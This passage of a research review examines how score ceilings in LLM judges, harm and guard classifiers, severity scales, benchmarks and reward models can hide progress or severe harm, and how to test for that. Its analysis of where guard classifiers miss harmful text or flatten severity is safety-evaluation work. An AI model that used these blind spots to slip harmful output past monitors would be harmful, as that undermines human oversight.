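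These results are consistent with scorers undervaluing work by people more capable than they are, but style is an equally plausible cause. Many of the experts wrote brief sketches or pointed to published results, whereas language models tend to spell out their steps. The judge's instructions also said that high-level arguments were not enough unless the solution justified them, so a judge that marked down a correct but sketchy proof was partly following them. To separate the two explanations, someone could rewrite the expert solutions in full and have the judge grade them again.

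The second method gives the solution to a language model as a worked example, then measures how often the model solves closely related problems whose answers are known. A correct solution should contain an approach that also works on the related problems. With the larger GPT-OSS model, this method scored a correct solution above a wrong one 80% of the time, compared with 71% for direct judging. It placed the expert's solution above the average wrong one for 83% of the problems, compared with 49% for direct judging. It also performed better than direct judging on the hardest problems.

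The method depends on suitable related problems. If they are too easy, the model solves them without help, and if they are too hard, even a good example makes no difference. Direct judging did better on a set of contest problems, which are easier than research problems. Its top choice was correct 94% of the time, compared with 86% for the indirect method.

The researchers labelled solutions only as correct or wrong, so they didn't test whether either method can distinguish degrees of excellence. A judge might separate correct proofs from flawed ones and still give the same score to a routine proof and a brilliant one. The indirect method's score is also capped, because a model can't solve more than 100% of the related problems. Two solutions that each enabled the model to solve all of them would tie, even if one contained a far more powerful idea.

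## Do harm classifiers register that one harm is worse than another?

A harm classifier's probability that an output is "unsafe" can be accurate without measuring how severe the harm is. This differs from an LLM judge's grade, which developers read as a measure of quality even when grades cluster near the top of the scale.

Suppose a classifier estimates the probability that a text breaks a safety policy. It gives 0.99 to a crude insult aimed at one person, and 0.60 to a technical answer that might help someone kill thousands of people but may be too vague to use. Both probabilities can be accurate, because the insult clearly breaks the policy and the answer is a borderline case. Sorting the texts by score would put the insult first. But if the answer has a 60% chance of being usable and would then do 10,000 times as much harm as the insult, its expected harm is about 6,000 times as great.

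A more accurate classifier wouldn't solve this. If it correctly classified the technical answer as dangerous, it would give that text 0.99 as well, and the two would tie. As classifiers improve, the probability they assign to every clearly harmful text approaches 1, so a perfect classifier would give all such texts the same score regardless of severity.

Real classifiers are imperfect, and their scores may partly track severity because grave harms are often easier to recognise than borderline ones. Measuring how closely the scores track severity requires texts with known levels of severity.

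### Detection at four levels of severity

*BingoGuard* (Yin, Laban and colleagues, 2025) defines severity scales for 11 topics, each with a safe level and four harmful ones. The levels depend on seven properties of a response, such as whether it discusses a harmful act or gives instructions, and whether it targets individuals or groups. For invasion of privacy, level 1 covers discussion, level 2 general instructions, level 3 detailed instructions and level 4 instructions that someone could act on directly. Yin and colleagues then built a test of 988 AI-generated responses, and experts checked each response's level.

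The table shows the percentage of responses at each level that seven models flagged as unsafe. GPT-4o is a general language model and the others are guard models.

| Model | Level 1 | Level 2 | Level 3 | Level 4 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Llama Guard 2 | 8.5 | 39.7 | 73.4 | 65.6 |
| Llama Guard 3 | 10.2 | 46.4 | 77.3 | 75.3 |
| WildGuard | 6.5 | 50.0 | 86.0 | 83.4 |
| MD-Judge | 17.2 | 62.3 | 90.3 | 90.4 |
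| ShieldGemma | 14.7 | 69.9 | 93.6 | 94.3 |
| GPT-4o | 21.1 | 68.5 | 93.4 | 93.3 |
| BingoGuard | 19.3 | 75.2 | 95.2 | 96.7 |

Detection rises steeply up to level 3, then levels off or falls. If the responses were spread evenly, each level would have about 250, so the drops of 2 or 3 points for Llama Guard 3 and WildGuard could easily be chance. Llama Guard 2's drop of 7.8 points is less likely to be. It is safer to conclude that detection stops improving than that it gets worse. The models already above 90% had little room to improve, but Llama Guard 3 still missed a quarter of the level 4 responses, so lack of room can't explain why it stopped improving.

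The low rates at level 1 may partly reflect different policies, since a guard that passes level 1 responses may be following its own policy correctly. When Yin and colleagues added level 1 responses to their own guard's training data, it did worse on other benchmarks, possibly because those benchmarks count such responses as safe.

People also disagree about which level a response belongs to. Six people labelled a sample of 200 responses, and each response received at least three labels. Their agreement was 0.53 on a scale where 0 is chance and 1 is perfect, or 0.67 on a measure that penalises near misses less. If people often confuse levels 3 and 4, some of the flattening may come from the labels.

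Yin and colleagues suspect that most of the harmful text in WildGuard's training data would fall into levels 3 and 4. This would help explain why WildGuard is weak at the lower levels, but not why it fails to improve at level 4. It also means level 4 was probably within WildGuard's training range, and the same may be true of the other guards. The test therefore shows that the guards are insensitive near the top of their training range, but doesn't test how they extrapolate to worse harms.

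### Probabilities at four levels of severity

A guard could flag two severity levels equally often and still give the worse texts higher probabilities of being unsafe. To check this, Yin and colleagues averaged the probability each guard assigned to "unsafe" at each level. Llama Guard 3's average was above 0.9 at all four levels and didn't rise steadily with severity. MD-Judge's averages were lower, but they didn't rise steadily either.

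Llama Guard 3's average probability of 0.9 seems to describe only the responses it flagged. It flagged just 10.2% of level 1 responses, and if it flags a text when the probability exceeds 0.5, the average over all level 1 responses could be at most 0.55. So once Llama Guard 3 has flagged a text, its probability gives little further information about how bad the text is.

Yin and colleagues also looked at 279 requests for which the test contained several responses. The probabilities failed to match the order of severity for 20% of these requests with Llama Guard 3, 25% with MD-Judge and 29% with BingoGuard. Random scores would give the wrong order at least half the time, so the probabilities carry some information about severity. But many of the correct orderings may involve a response so mildly harmful that the classifier gives it an intermediate probability of being harmful at all. Comparing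 only responses at levels 3 and 4 would be a better test of severity.

BingoGuard made the most ordering mistakes, even though its average probability followed the severity levels more closely than the other two guards' averages. So even when a guard's average probability rises with severity, a reviewer can't necessarily rely on how it orders individual texts.

Yin and colleagues attribute the weak link to training that uses the labels "safe" and "unsafe" but not severity. One would expect a weak link from the usual loss function.

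*Safety Reconstructed* tested guard models by revealing prompts from left to right, a tenth at a time. Existing guards' estimated probability of harm often jumped from low to nearly 1 as soon as a suspicious phrase appeared, even when the full prompt was harmless. WildGuard also wrongly flagged 23% of a separate set of harmless prompts with alarming wording, such as questions about killing mosquitoes. A score that jumps close to 1 at the first suspicious phrase has almost no room to rise if the rest of the text is far worse.

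### Guards with almost no intermediate scores

Some guards write out their reasoning before giving a verdict, which can push their probabilities even closer to 0 or 1. Na (2026), in *When Are Reasoning-Based Guardrails Not Efficient?*, tested a 3-billion-parameter reasoning guard that checks both text and images, and found that 99.8% of its scores were at 0 or 1.

This matters when an operator wants to limit false alarms, for example by blocking no more than 1% of safe texts. With a smooth score, the operator can raise the threshold until only 1% of safe texts exceed it. But if 5% of safe texts and most harmful texts score exactly 1, no threshold can separate the two groups. When Na limited false positives to 1%, the reasoning guard kept only about a tenth of its recall, the share of harmful texts it catches.

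A plausible cause is that the guard's reasoning already contains a conclusion before the verdict, which makes the final word almost certain. Averaging several runs recovered intermediate scores for the LLM judges that graded mathematics, but here the average would still be 0 or 1 for most inputs. When Na had the guard write its reasoning again, the verdict changed for only 2.5% of texts and 7.8% of images.

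Na's alternative, ResponseGuard, turns the request, the response and any image into a single representation without writing any reasoning. It then compares this representation with two learned reference points for safe content and four for harmful content. The logit is the difference between the two similarity scores and ranges from −10 to 10, so the highest possible probability is about 0.99995.

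ResponseGuard's scores are spread more evenly, but they measure how closely a text resembles four harmful reference points, not how much damage it could do. A typical harmful text could score higher than a much worse one that resembles none of them. Na's tests used existing benchmarks with safe and unsafe labels, so they don't show whether this happens. The tests also included only one family of reasoning guards, and others may give less extreme scores.

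### Why calibration doesn't add severity

A classifier is well calibrated if, for example, 80% of the texts it scores at 0.8 are harmful. Researchers often measure this with the *expected calibration error*, the average gap between a model's confidence and its accuracy. A low error means the probabilities are accurate, but it provides no information about how severe the harms are.

*Safety-Flag* (Hu, 2026) compared six general language models with four guards, using about 200 items from each of several safety benchmarks. The guards had an average calibration error of 0.13 on benchmarks that didn't overlap with their known training data, compared with 0.205 for the general models.

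All six general models were overconfident. Hu corrected them with *temperature scaling*, which divides every logit by the same number. The best divisor for Llama 3.1 8B was 9, so a logit of 9 becomes 1 and the probability falls from 0.9999 to 0.73. The scaling reduced the general models' calibration error by a factor of 2.8 to 6.

The scores then look much less saturated, but dividing all the logits by the same positive number does not change their order or any decision made at a threshold of 0.5. If a crude insult outranked a dangerous technical answer before the correction, it still does afterwards.

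*Safety Reconstructed* describes a guard with a different kind of score:

score = log P(text, given "unsafe") − log P(text, given "safe")

The guard uses a language model to estimate how probable the text would be under each label, then chooses the label that makes the text more probable. Its average calibration error was 0.088, versus 0.138 for the Qwen team's guard. Its probabilities also rose more gradually than that guard's as prompts were revealed.

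The score has no fixed upper limit, so it could in principle keep rising beyond the training range, but it measures how strong the evidence is that a text belongs to the unsafe class. Because the method adds up evidence from many words, a long, mildly abusive text might score higher than a short but far more dangerous instruction.

### Scales that try to measure severity

Developers can instead ask a model to grade severity directly, which is harder than deciding whether a text is unsafe. When Yin and colleagues asked GPT-4o to assign their severity levels, its F1 score, which penalizes both missed cases and false positives, was 44 out of 100. It rose to 54 after the model saw five examples. Guard models trained on severity labels did better. But even a model that used its scale perfectly could not distinguish between harms that the scale puts at the same level.

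In *From Hard Refusals to Safe-Completions*, a study of a training method for GPT-5, Yuan, Sriskandarajah and colleagues (2025) at OpenAI had a reasoning model grade the harm in responses as negligible, low, moderate or high. The grade combines the severity of the worst outcome with its likelihood. A response is graded "high" if its worst case is severe or if it is very likely to cause moderate harm, so a probable moderate harm can get the same grade as a possible catastrophe.

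The scale can still show useful differences below its maximum. Among unsafe responses to prompts about biological risks, 42.7% of the older model o3's were moderate or high in harm, compared with 14.7% of GPT-5 Thinking's. But a severe outcome and one a hundred times worse would get the same grade.

In training, Yuan and colleagues calculated the reward by multiplying a helpfulness score by a separate safety score from 0 to 1. Minor or borderline violations reduce the safety score partly, while "severe or definitive" ones reduce it to 0. A clear but limited violation can therefore get the same zero reward as a catastrophic one. Denying a reward to both is the main purpose, but if every response the policy tries for a given prompt scores 0, the reward doesn't favour the least dangerous one.

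A harm scale with more points doesn't necessarily distinguish better between the most severe harms. *MME-Safety* (Shi, Lyu and colleagues, 2026) uses a scale from 0 to 10 for a benchmark of 3,801 requests that combine text with images. Scores from 1 to 3 mean minor, reversible harm, and 4 to 6 mean irreversible but nonlethal harm. The top band, from 7 to 10, covers both lethal and catastrophic outcomes and includes 30.8% of the benchmark. One death and a million deaths belong in the same band, and its definition doesn't explain how to choose between a 7 and a 10.

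GPT-4o assigned these scores based on the harm the user intended. Shi and colleagues had it score two versions of each request, then gave the same scores to other versions with the same intent. The labels are therefore consistent, but they can't show whether one model's response is more harmful than another's.

Other scales measure how useful a response would be to someone planning harm. *FUSE* (Jin, Zhang and colleagues, 2026) scores responses out of 100, with up to 25 points each for completeness, ease of implementation, accessibility of the necessary resources, and novelty compared with public information. None of these components measures how many people could be hurt, so complete instructions for a limited harm could score higher than partial instructions for a catastrophe. Once a component reaches 25, further improvements to it don't raise the score.

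The LLM judge also rated harm 18.4 points higher on average than three human experts did. If it added the same amount to every response, anything the experts rated above about 82 would reach the maximum. The judge's ranking of responses correlated with the experts' ranking at 0.63, where 1 would be perfect. Jin and colleagues therefore recommend using it to compare models, not to measure absolute risk. In their tests, which covered chemical and biological risks, the average harm scores of the 12 models were within 8.6 points of each other. The models may have been that similar, or the judge may have compressed the differences between them.

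A scale can also give its top score for complete compliance with a harmful request. *HarmMetric Eval* (Yang, Zheng and colleagues, 2025) quotes a rubric from earlier work that gives 10 out of 10 to a response that fully breaks the rules and answers comprehensively. Comprehensive answers to a minor request and a catastrophic one would both score 10. The benchmark compares nearly 20 harm measures by testing whether they rank harmful responses above harmless ones. A measure could pass this test perfectly without distinguishing a serious harm from a worse one.

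Owiredu-Ashley (2026), in *Beyond Attack-Success Rate*, graded the actions of AI agents on a seven-level scale based on whether an action could be undone, whether it affected other people, and whether it gave someone new access. The top level is for a series of increasingly serious harmful actions. Three LLM judges agreed with a rule-based grader on 86% to 97% of 188 cases, but all three placed each of the three top-level cases two levels too low because they graded the worst single action and missed the escalation. Three cases are weak evidence about judges in general, but they show that high overall agreement can hide a complete failure at the top of a scale.

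An alternative would be a scale with no maximum, where each extra point means ten times as much harm. This would remove the hard cap, but someone would have to estimate the size of harms that haven't happened, and a model trained on those estimates could still level off for harms worse than any in its training data.

### Blocked at the maximum or missed altogether

A system that only blocks harmful text doesn't need to rank it by severity, so saturation at the maximum score doesn't affect what it blocks. But if the threshold is 0.5 and an unfamiliar kind of harm scores 0.2, the system lets it through.

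Hu's results show how often guards miss harmful text. The table gives the average for each guard over six benchmarks.

| Guard | Harmless items wrongly flagged | Harmful items missed |
|---|---|---|
| Llama Guard 3 | 4.8% | 34.5% |
| WildGuard | 13.1% | 10.9% |
| ShieldGemma | 3.8% | 50.2% |
| Aegis | 18.7% | 16.7% |

ShieldGemma, whose policy covers only four types of harm, missed most of the harmful items in BeaverTails, a benchmark with 14 categories. WildGuard and Aegis missed fewer items overall, but the training data for each overlapped with one of the six benchmarks. The results therefore show that coverage matters. Hu used only two labels, so the results don't show whether the missed items were especially severe.

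A guard can also miss harmful text even when its scores separate that text from safe text. In *Safety Reconstructed*, the smallest ShieldGemma model scored 91 out of 100 on one dataset for ranking harmful responses above safe ones, measured across all thresholds, but its F1 at the standard threshold of 0.5 was only 26. Many harmful responses evidently scored below 0.5 but above most of the safe ones, so a lower threshold would have caught them. However, if an unfamiliar harm scores no higher than ordinary safe text, any threshold low enough to catch it would also block much of the safe text.

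Both problems can affect the same guard at the same level of severity. Llama Guard 3 flagged 75.3% of BingoGuard's level 4 responses, with an average probability above 0.9, and missed the other 24.7%. A developer who looked only for scores near 1 would notice the saturation but overlook the missed responses.

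## What could a saturated score hide?

People rarely read the thousands of outputs behind a test result. They look at averages and trends, or pass the scores directly to a training algorithm, and a ceiling on the scores distorts each of these differently.

### Steady progress that looks like a slowdown

Suppose a developer tests five successive models with a judge that grades answers out of 10. The judge is accurate up to 10 and gives a 10 to anything better. The true quality of each model's answers follows a normal distribution with a standard deviation of 2, and the average rises by 2 points with each new model.

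| Model | True average | Average grade | Gain in grade | Answers that get a 10 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| A | 6 | 5.98 | – | 2% |
| B | 8 | 7.83 | 1.85 | 16% |
| C | 10 | 9.20 | 1.37 | 50% |
| D | 12 | 9.83 | 0.63 | 84% |
| E | 14 | 9.98 | 0.15 | 98% |

Anyone who plotted the grades would think progress had almost stopped by model E, even though E improved on D as much as B improved on A.

Suppose the developer has promised to add stronger safeguards once a model averages 9.9. Model C has a true average of 10, so it should trigger the safeguards, but its average grade is only 9.20. Model D also falls short, and E is the first to pass. If a new model comes out every four months, the safeguards arrive eight months late. A threshold of 9 would have worked, because C passes it with or without the cap. A threshold above 10 would never take effect.

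Rules based on improvement can fail too. If the developer repeats its full safety tests only when a model gains more than 1 point, it will retest B and C but not D and E.

The share of answers that get a 10 contains some of the missing information. In a normal distribution, shares of 2%, 16%, 50%, 84% and 98% are about one standard deviation apart, so a statistician could recover the steady progress from the last column. This works only if the true qualities are normally distributed, and the estimates become imprecise near the top. With 100 test answers, one more score of 10 moves the estimate for model E by about half a point, and if all 100 answers get a 10, the estimate has no upper limit.

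### How evaluators deal with a ceiling

METR, a nonprofit that evaluates AI systems, has had this problem with a set of test tasks, which has a ceiling even without a learned scorer. METR measures a task's length by how long a human expert would take, and a model's *time horizon* is the task length at which it succeeds half the time. METR's *Task-Completion Time Horizons of Frontier AI Models* explains that the evaluators fit a curve that predicts success from task length and find where it crosses 50%. They can place that point accurately only if the model still fails enough of the longer tasks.

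By early 2026, there were too few such tasks. In *I underestimated AI capabilities (again)*, Cotra (2026) put the time horizon of Anthropic's Claude Opus 4.6 at about 12 hours, with a 95% confidence interval from 5.3 to 66 hours. Cotra, who works at METR, called the benchmark "nearly saturated". It had 19 software tasks estimated to take people more than eight hours, and the model solved 14 of them at least some of the time. METR eventually warned on its time horizons page that measurements above 16 hours were unreliable.

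The choice of curve also affected the results. In March, METR (2026) estimated that reasonable alternatives would lower recent models' 50% time horizons by up to 35%. They would raise the 80% horizons, the length of task a model completes 80% of the time, by up to 100%.

One remedy is to add harder tasks, but this can change the measured trend as well as extend it. In January, METR (2026) increased the number of tasks lasting eight hours or more from 14 to 31. Its estimate of how long the time horizon has taken to double since 2024 fell from 109 days to 89. METR thinks the new tasks probably have a slightly different mix of difficulty, so the faster trend isn't necessarily progress that the old tasks had hidden.

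METR added even longer tasks in its November update, *AI R&D-relevant model capabilities are improving rapidly* (Kinniment, Shetty and colleagues, 2026), which reports that these capabilities are also getting harder to measure. In March, Cotra had guessed that time horizons would pass 100 hours by the end of the year, but that METR might struggle to create software tasks that could measure them.

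The update also includes tasks that call for judgement. According to Newsroom America's *METR's Updated Time Horizon Plot Shows AI Gains Continue on Verifiable Tasks* (2026), models designed new AI evaluations, which METR researchers scored. The researchers considered none of the designs useful, but they placed newer models such as Claude Opus 5.5 "borderline above the bar" on this kind of task, compared with "clearly below the bar" for models a year earlier. A count of useful designs could have stayed at zero throughout, so a score can also hide progress at the bottom of its range.

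A curve can flatten without a ceiling if the steps along it are unequal. Fithian (2026), in *On the estimation and validity of AI time horizons*, reanalysed results for 228 tasks and 26 AI systems and found that difficulty for AI barely rises between tasks of 2 minutes and 30 minutes. Going from 3 minutes to 30 is therefore much easier than going from 30 minutes to 5 hours, although both are tenfold increases. If progress slows after 30 minutes, it may be because the tasks have become harder.

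### Averages that leave out the worst harm

A ceiling on harm scores can distort the average even when very few outputs exceed it. Suppose an AI system causes 100 incidents, of which 99 have a severity of 4 and one has a severity of 400, meaning that it does 100 times as much damage. The true average severity is (99 × 4 + 400) / 100 = 7.96. On a scale that ends at 4, the worst incident also counts as a 4, so the average is 4.00, the same as if it had been no worse than the others, even though it did just over half of all the damage.

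A capped score can even show harm falling when it is rising. Suppose an update cuts the number of incidents to 50, but two of them now have a severity of 400. The developer would report that harm had halved, from 400 to 200 on the capped scale, when the true total had risen by about a quarter, from 796 to 992.

A scale without a maximum would fix the arithmetic, but rare events would still make the average unstable. If investigators examined a random half of the original 100 incidents, they would have an even chance of missing the worst one. Their average would be 4.00 if they missed it and 11.92 if they found it. Because such an average is a poor summary, it would help to report the incidents at the top of the scale separately and describe each one.

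Most safety benchmarks don't measure severity. In *How Should AI Safety Benchmarks Benchmark Safety?*, Yu, Engelmann and colleagues (2026) reviewed 210 benchmarks and found that 166 relied mainly or only on yes-or-no outcomes, such as whether an attack succeeded, which amounts to a severity scale with a maximum of 1. Only 36 distinguished levels of severity, and 14 of those gave a principled justification for the levels. For the other 22, it may be unclear whether moving from level 1 to level 2 adds as much harm as moving from 3 to 4, and we can't interpret an average of the levels without knowing this.

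Yu and colleagues recommend measuring risk as severity multiplied by likelihood. They estimate how often people would encounter a harmful answer by multiplying the share of harmful requests that a model answers by how common such requests are in real use. Claude 3 Haiku, an older Anthropic model, refused 97.8% of self-harm requests and 95.1% of hate and toxicity requests. Hate and toxicity requests are also more common, so by this formula harmful answers would be about six times as frequent in that category. Self-harm would still be the larger risk if an average self-harm answer did more than six times as much damage. A severity scale that gives both kinds of answer its top score can't show which risk is larger.

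### Training on a flat reward

When a reward model provides the training signal, a ceiling on its scores limits how good the policy can become. Zhang and colleagues, who studied rubrics for strong and weak answers, also analysed how reward errors affect the trained policy. Their theory starts from the usual objective, the expected reward minus β times the KL divergence from the starting policy, where β sets how heavily training penalises change. The best policy under this objective gives each answer its starting probability times e^(score/β), rescaled so that the probabilities add up to 1.

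Let R be the true reward of an answer and f(R) the score that the reward model gives it. Let F(R) be the share of the starting policy's answers that have a lower true reward, and let E mean the average over the starting policy's answers. For a single prompt, Proposition 1 in Zhang and colleagues gives three results:

expected true reward = E[R · e^(f(R)/β)] / E[e^(f(R)/β)]

win rate = E[F(R) · e^(f(R)/β)] / E[e^(f(R)/β)]

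KL divergence = E[(f(R)/β) · e^(f(R)/β)] / E[e^(f(R)/β)] − log E[e^(f(R)/β)]

The win rate is the chance that an answer from the new policy beats one from the starting policy. The first two formulas are weighted averages whose weights grow exponentially with the score, so the result depends mostly on how the reward model scores the best answers.

If quality R is an answer's percentile among the starting policy's answers, an answer at 0.8 is better than 80% of them. An accurate reward is then f(R) = R, while a saturated reward is accurate up to 0.8 and gives 0.8 to everything better. With β at 0.1, the accurate reward gives the best answer a weight of e^10, or about 22,000, and an answer at 0.8 a weight of e^8, or about 3,000. The saturated reward gives both a weight of about 3,000. Under the saturated reward, the best 1% of answers make up 3.3% of what the new policy writes, compared with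 9.5% under the accurate reward.

| Penalty | Flat reward: win rate | Flat reward: KL | Accurate reward: win rate | Accurate reward: KL | Accurate reward at the flat reward's KL: win rate |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| β = 0.1 | 0.83 | 0.87 | 0.90 | 1.30 | 0.85 |
| β approaching 0 | 0.90 | 1.61 | 1.00 | No limit | 0.93 |

Most of the gap between 0.83 and 0.90 arises because the flat reward moves the policy less far from its starting point. At the same KL divergence as the flat reward, the accurate reward gives a win rate of about 0.85. A developer could lower β to move the policy further, but the flat reward would never take the win rate above 0.90, because at that point the policy writes only answers from the top fifth, with no preference among them.

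A reversed ranking is worse than a flat top. If the reward model ranks the top fifth of answers in exactly the wrong order, the win rate rises to about 0.85 as β falls, then drops towards 0.80 because the policy concentrates on the worst of these answers. With a flat top, the win rate never falls as β gets smaller. This agrees with Zhang and colleagues' broader finding that errors among the best answers matter most. In their calculations, a reward that ranked only the top 10% correctly soon came close to the best achievable win rate, even though it misgraded everything else.

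These results describe the best policy in theory, which training may not reach. They also cover only answers the starting policy could already write, so a win rate of 1.00 means always matching its best answer, not surpassing it.

### Why learning slows near the ceiling

A ceiling also affects how quickly the policy improves. Razin and colleagues prove that even an accurate reward model can train a policy slowly if the *reward variance*, the spread of scores across the policy's likely answers, is low. The time needed for a given improvement grows at least in proportion to the variance raised to the power −1/3. If the variance falls by a factor of 1,000, the minimum time increases tenfold, other things being equal.

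At the start of training, the flat reward in the example has a variance of 0.068, compared with 0.083 for the accurate one, so the minimum time for an improvement is only 7% longer. But if the policy improves until 99% of its answers score 0.8 and the rest score 0.7, the variance falls to about 0.0001, and the minimum time for the next improvement is about nine times what it was at the start. Saturation therefore slows training most when the policy is already good, as with the translation judge whose reward levelled off early.

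The variance depends on the policy as well as the reward model, so a reward model that trains a weak policy well may be of little use for training a stronger one. In experiments with language models of up to 8 billion parameters, Razin and colleagues found that training on a proxy reward with higher variance could even produce a better policy than training on the true reward.

Shang, Strauss and colleagues (2026), in *When Errors Can Be Beneficial*, give a reason to worry less about the very best answers. They prove that if a reward is wrong only for answers that the starting policy is very unlikely to write, the errors barely affect the outcome, as long as training doesn't go on too long. A reward model that underrates a brilliant proof therefore does little damage if the policy would almost never write one. But this isn't very reassuring, because an accurate reward would not have led the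 policy to the proof either.

This seems to conflict with the finding that errors among the best answers matter most, but the two analyses differ. Zhang and colleagues calculate the best policy under the objective, which can give a rare answer a large share of the probability if its score is high enough. Shang and colleagues instead follow how training changes the policy step by step. In the simplest version of their theory, an answer's logit grows in proportion to its current probability times how far its reward exceeds the average. If a good answer has a probability of 10%, a brilliant one has 0.1%, and a saturated reward model scores them equally, the good answer's logit grows 100 times as fast.

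Shang and colleagues also prove that, even with an accurate reward, mediocre answers can delay training for arbitrarily long if the model is more likely to produce them than the best ones. Scoring mediocre answers lower than they deserve can then speed up learning. A flat reward does the opposite when it scores a merely good answer as highly as the best. The proofs use a simplified policy and a single prompt, but experiments with language models supported some of their practical implications.

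### When saturation does no damage

Saturation is harmless when every output above the ceiling should get the same treatment, as when a harm classifier only has to block or allow text. A company that needs an acceptable translation loses little by choosing at random among those that score 10, as long as those scores are accurate. Some developers limit rewards on purpose because they trust the highest scores least.

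A ceiling is also harmless if few outputs reach it. In the example with five models, the cap lowers model A's average grade by only 0.02 points and model B's by 0.17, so a comparison between them is nearly accurate.

Other measures can reveal what a saturated score misses if they don't have the same ceiling. If models D and E both average nearly 10 but E completes twice as many difficult tasks, the developer will notice the advance. Expert reviewers can explain why one answer is better than another even if both deserve full marks, and reports of real incidents can include the number of people hurt. Newsroom America also mentions OpenAI's finding that its models did worse on real-world tasks assigned by employees than on the easier, more checkable tasks in METR's original set, so the second measure corrected an overly favourable impression.

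These measures also have limits. Task success can't exceed 100%, experts rating answers from 1 to 5 can't go above 5 any more than an LLM judge can, and incident reports arrive only after the harm. A developer could still make a safety threshold more reliable by acting when any one of several measures reaches a set level, so that a ceiling on one doesn't delay the response.

There seems to be no well-documented case in which the ceiling of a reward model, LLM judge or harm classifier hid a real advance or a serious harm. METR's experience in early 2026 is the closest parallel, but the ceiling was in the tasks rather than the scorer, and the evaluators knew about it. Cotra could also point to work outside the benchmark, such as a web browser and a C compiler written by AI agents, which would take people weeks or months. The lack of cases is only weak evidence that the problem is rare, because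 documenting a hidden advance or harm requires a second measure that reveals it.

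## How can saturation be tested for?

The most direct test is to leave the best or most harmful examples out of a scorer's training data, then see how it scores them. Brown and colleagues' T-REX experiments were an early test of this kind. Developers can run this test on any scorer they can retrain. For other scorers, they need outputs whose true order they know independently of the scorer.

### The hold-out test

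Suppose a developer has 10,000 answers with quality labels that they trust. The test has five steps:

1. Sort the answers by label and set aside the top 10%.
2. Set aside a random tenth of the remaining answers as a comparison group.
3. Train the scorer on the rest, without using either group to choose its settings.
4. Score both groups.
5. Compare the scores with the labels, separately for each group.

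The developer should choose the cut-off before training. *Generated storm lifecycles fill the rare-event tail of short rainfall records* (2026) describes a storm-generating model that its developers checked against withheld real storms. They fixed the severity ranking and the exclusion rule in advance, so they could not have tuned the model to match those storms.

Four statistics are worth reporting for each group: the *slope*, or how much the score rises for each extra point of true quality; *pairwise accuracy*, or the share of pairs in which the better answer scores higher; the saturation rate; and the share of scores above the highest score in training.

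| Scorer's behaviour | Slope in the top group | Pairwise accuracy in the top group | Scores above the training maximum |
|---|---|---|---|
| Extrapolates correctly | Same as in the comparison group | High | Many |
| Compression | Lower, but above 0 | High, unless the scores are noisy | Some |
| Saturation | About 0 | About 50% | Few or none, if the plateau is at the training maximum |
| Reversed ranking | Below 0 | Below 50% | Possibly some |

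The 50% score for saturation depends on how the developer counts ties. *Why is Your Language Model a Poor Implicit Reward Model?* counts a tie as half a correct answer, so a scorer that gives every output the same score gets 50%. If ties counted as errors, the same scorer would get 0%, which would look like a reversed ranking.

The developer should compare answers from each group to the same prompt, because a reward model's zero point can differ from prompt to prompt. Including ordinary answers in an unfamiliar style also helps. If their scores jump too, the scorer may be overestimating anything unfamiliar.

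### Results from materials and molecules

Materials scientists run tests like this because they want to find substances with more extreme properties than any they know. In *Achieving Robust Extrapolation in Materials Property Prediction via Decoupled Transfer Learning*, Sugiura and Mizoguchi (2026) predicted formation energy, which measures how stable a compound is. From a set of 9,024 layered compounds, they trained only on those with energies between −1.7 and 0.1 electronvolts (eV) per atom, then tested on compounds above or below that range.

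The study compared two methods. The first adjusted all the layers of a graph neural network, which represents a crystal as a set of linked atoms. Its predictions clustered near the training range. The second took three networks already trained on another chemical task, left them unchanged, and fed their internal representations into a simple regression method. Its predictions reached well beyond the training range. On the withheld energies, the second method had an R² of 0.975, compared with 0.914 for the first.

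The method could fail to extrapolate and still have an R² of 0.914 because the withheld compounds came from both ends of the scale. Suppose their energies were spread evenly over 1 eV beyond each boundary. A model that predicted −1.7 for all the stable compounds and 0.1 for all the unstable ones would be completely saturated, yet its R² would be 0.84. The slope therefore needs to be measured separately at each end.

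Sugiura and Mizoguchi also trained models on alloys from a 2018 database and tested them on alloys added by 2021. The highest energy was 1.575 eV per atom in the training data and 4.416 in the test data. For alloys above the training maximum, the typical error was 2.778 for the fully trained network and 0.881 for the simple regressor on separately learned features. The same kind of regressor on hand-designed features had an error of 2.262, so a simple regressor was not enough without good features.

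Part of the improvement may come from using three networks instead of one. The regressor also relied on nearby training examples, like the kernel method whose predictions never exceeded the training maximum in Lee and colleagues' toy problem. Sugiura and Mizoguchi say that the regressor can extrapolate only if the new materials are not too far from the training data. Ridge regression, which doesn't rely on nearby examples, also made predictions beyond the training range, though with somewhat larger errors.

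A scorer can also level off and still rank extreme examples with some accuracy. In *Is Self-Supervised Pretraining Good for Extrapolation in Molecular Property Prediction?*, Takashige, Suzumura and colleagues (2023) withheld from training the molecules with the largest values of an electronic property. Their model rarely predicted values above about 8, roughly the highest value in training. Pretraining it on the structure of molecules reduced the average error by less than 10%, but raised the correlation between the predicted and true rankings from 0.26 to 0.52.

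These correlations may be too optimistic, because they come from the point in training when the model had the lowest error on the withheld molecules. Someone predicting truly unknown molecules could not choose that point. For most versions of the model, the correlation fell below zero within ten passes through the training data.

### From proteins to text

Padmakumar, Pang and colleagues (2023) used hold-outs for proteins and text in *Extrapolative Controlled Sequence Generation via Iterative Refinement*. They trained a scorer on proteins with stability values from −4 to 10, where lower means more stable. Another model then edited a protein over ten rounds, and in each round the scorer chose the best of five candidates. FoldX, a physics-based program, calculated the stability of the results.

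The scores almost levelled off between rounds 5 and 10. The average score moved only from −3.45 to −3.57, while the share of proteins with a calculated stability below −5 rose from 4% to 36%. The final proteins had an average calculated stability of −4.66. The scorer was still useful, since only 6% of proteins got below −5 without it. But much of its guidance may have come in the early rounds, when the proteins were within its training range.

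For text, the researchers trained a scorer on Yelp reviews with 2 to 4 stars and used it to guide a model that rewrote reviews to be more positive or more negative. A second scorer, trained on reviews with 1 to 5 stars, rated the rewritten reviews above 4.5 or below 1.5 stars 61% of the time with the first scorer's guidance and 38% without it. This suggests that the first scorer could recognise sentiment somewhat stronger than in its training data. The success rates don't show whether its scores kept rising in proportion, and the final check relied on another learned model. *Learning Extrapolative Sequence Transformations from Markov Chains* (2025) used the same pair of scorers to test a newer editing method.

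Sentiment is probably an easy case because, unlike the quality of a proof, it can be increased with a simple edit. Padmakumar and colleagues note that adding adverbs of degree strengthens sentiment, and a word like "very" has much the same effect on a good review as on an excellent one.

Quality also has no physical unit. An extra electronvolt is the same amount of energy anywhere on the scale, but the step from 4 to 5 in a human rating may be a larger improvement than the step from 2 to 3. A change in slope could therefore come from how raters use the scale rather than from the scorer. Pairwise accuracy avoids this problem because it needs only the order of the answers. A test could also score something measurable, such as how fast a program runs, though the result would apply only to that quantity.

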